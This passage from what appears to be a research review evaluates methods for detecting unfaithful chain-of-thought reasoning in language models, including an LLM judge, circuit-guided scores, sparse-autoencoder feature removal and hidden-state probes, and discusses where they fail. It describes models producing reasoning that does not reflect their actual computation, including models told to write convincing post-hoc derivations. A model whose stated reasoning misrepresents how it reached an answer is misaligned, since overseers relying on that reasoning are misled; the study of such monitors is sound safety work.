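| Algebra | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| Biomedicine | 79.7 | 79.2 |

The judge does slightly better on average than the circuit-guided method, even though it has no access to the model's internals. The comparison is rough, because the circuit-guided method needs some of the labelled chains for training and the two may not have been tested on the same chains. The judge also has an advantage, because the benchmark's instructions for language models describe much the same signs of unfaithfulness as those it gives annotators.

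The circuit-guided score transferred well between some subjects. When trained on biomedical questions, it did about as well on logic as a version trained on logic. But in most transfers to or from algebra, it kept less than half of its usual F1 score. A score that measured a general mismatch between words and computation should depend less on the subject.

### The concept-overlap test

The test of Wang, Wang and colleagues, which compares a direct answer with one that follows a chain of thought, needs no labelled chains. The features come from a sparse autoencoder applied to the hidden state at the answer position in both runs. The score is the fall in the answer's probability when the researchers remove the shared features from the direct run:

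Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removing the shared features)

They interpret a large Δp as evidence of faithfulness. The intervention matters because overlap alone was a weak predictor of the shared features' effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, an above-median Δp was only about 8% more common than among all cases.

Wang, Wang and colleagues checked the test by removing other sets of features for comparison, rather than by scoring it against chains with known labels. Removing the same number of random features that were active in only one run had almost no effect. Removing the strongest features of the direct run had only slightly more effect than removing the shared ones. These controls show that the shared features matter for the answer, but not that chains with a high Δp are faithful.

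The two could easily differ. The researchers include only cases in which the model gives the same answer with and without the chain. If both hidden states represent that answer, say "Paris", removing the representation will lower the probability of "Paris" even if the model ignored its chain. A chain may also lead the model to the answer by a method it doesn't use when answering directly. Δp could then be low even though the chain describes its own run correctly.

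Δp also varied by layer and was generally highest in the middle-to-late layers. It stayed high across most layers in the Qwen3 models but was high in only a few layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A single score for a chain would therefore depend partly on which layer the researchers chose.

### What a trained detector may be measuring

A detector trained on FaithCoT-Bench learns to predict two annotators' judgments of a text. Those judgments may be related to faithfulness, but so are other properties of the chain, most clearly whether its answer is right. VERITAS has an average balanced accuracy of 0.72 with Qwen3 and 0.70 with Llama across the benchmark's four parts. Knowing only whether the answer was wrong gives about 0.70 on nearly the same chains, though that figure pools all four parts, which may make it higher than an average over the parts.

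VERITAS does not receive the correct answers, but Yuan's probes show that hidden states can reveal whether a reasoning chain will go wrong. Neither VERITAS nor the circuit-guided score has separate results for right and wrong answers, so it is unclear how much either method detects besides errors.

Angdembay and colleagues tested more directly whether a detector trained on one kind of unfaithfulness also works on another. They gave seven models the right answer and told them to write a convincing derivation. Probes could distinguish these artificial derivations from ordinary solutions in every model. But probes from the two models they tested on FaithCoT-Bench did not reliably detect the chains of thought that annotators had labelled unfaithful, which are the kind detectors are meant to catch.

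Probes trained on chains with unmentioned hints did somewhat better. In Llama 3.1 8B, they distinguished faithful from unfaithful chains with wrong answers at an average AUC of 0.616. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same kind of probe failed when the hints came from maths problems and showed only a weak effect when they came from logic questions. The researchers removed the hints before running the models over the finished chains again, so the hidden states could reflect the question and the chain's text, but not the hint that had influenced the original run.

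There is some evidence that hidden states add information that a judge misses. On 144 of Llama's chains with wrong answers, GPT-4o-mini as judge had an AUC of 0.599 and a probe on hidden states had 0.656. Their scores were almost unrelated, and combining them raised the AUC to 0.699. But both were still scored against the annotators' opinion, so the probe may have detected features of the text that the annotators noticed and the judge missed. A more decisive test would use chains that read alike but have different known origins, and hidden states recorded as the model wrote them.
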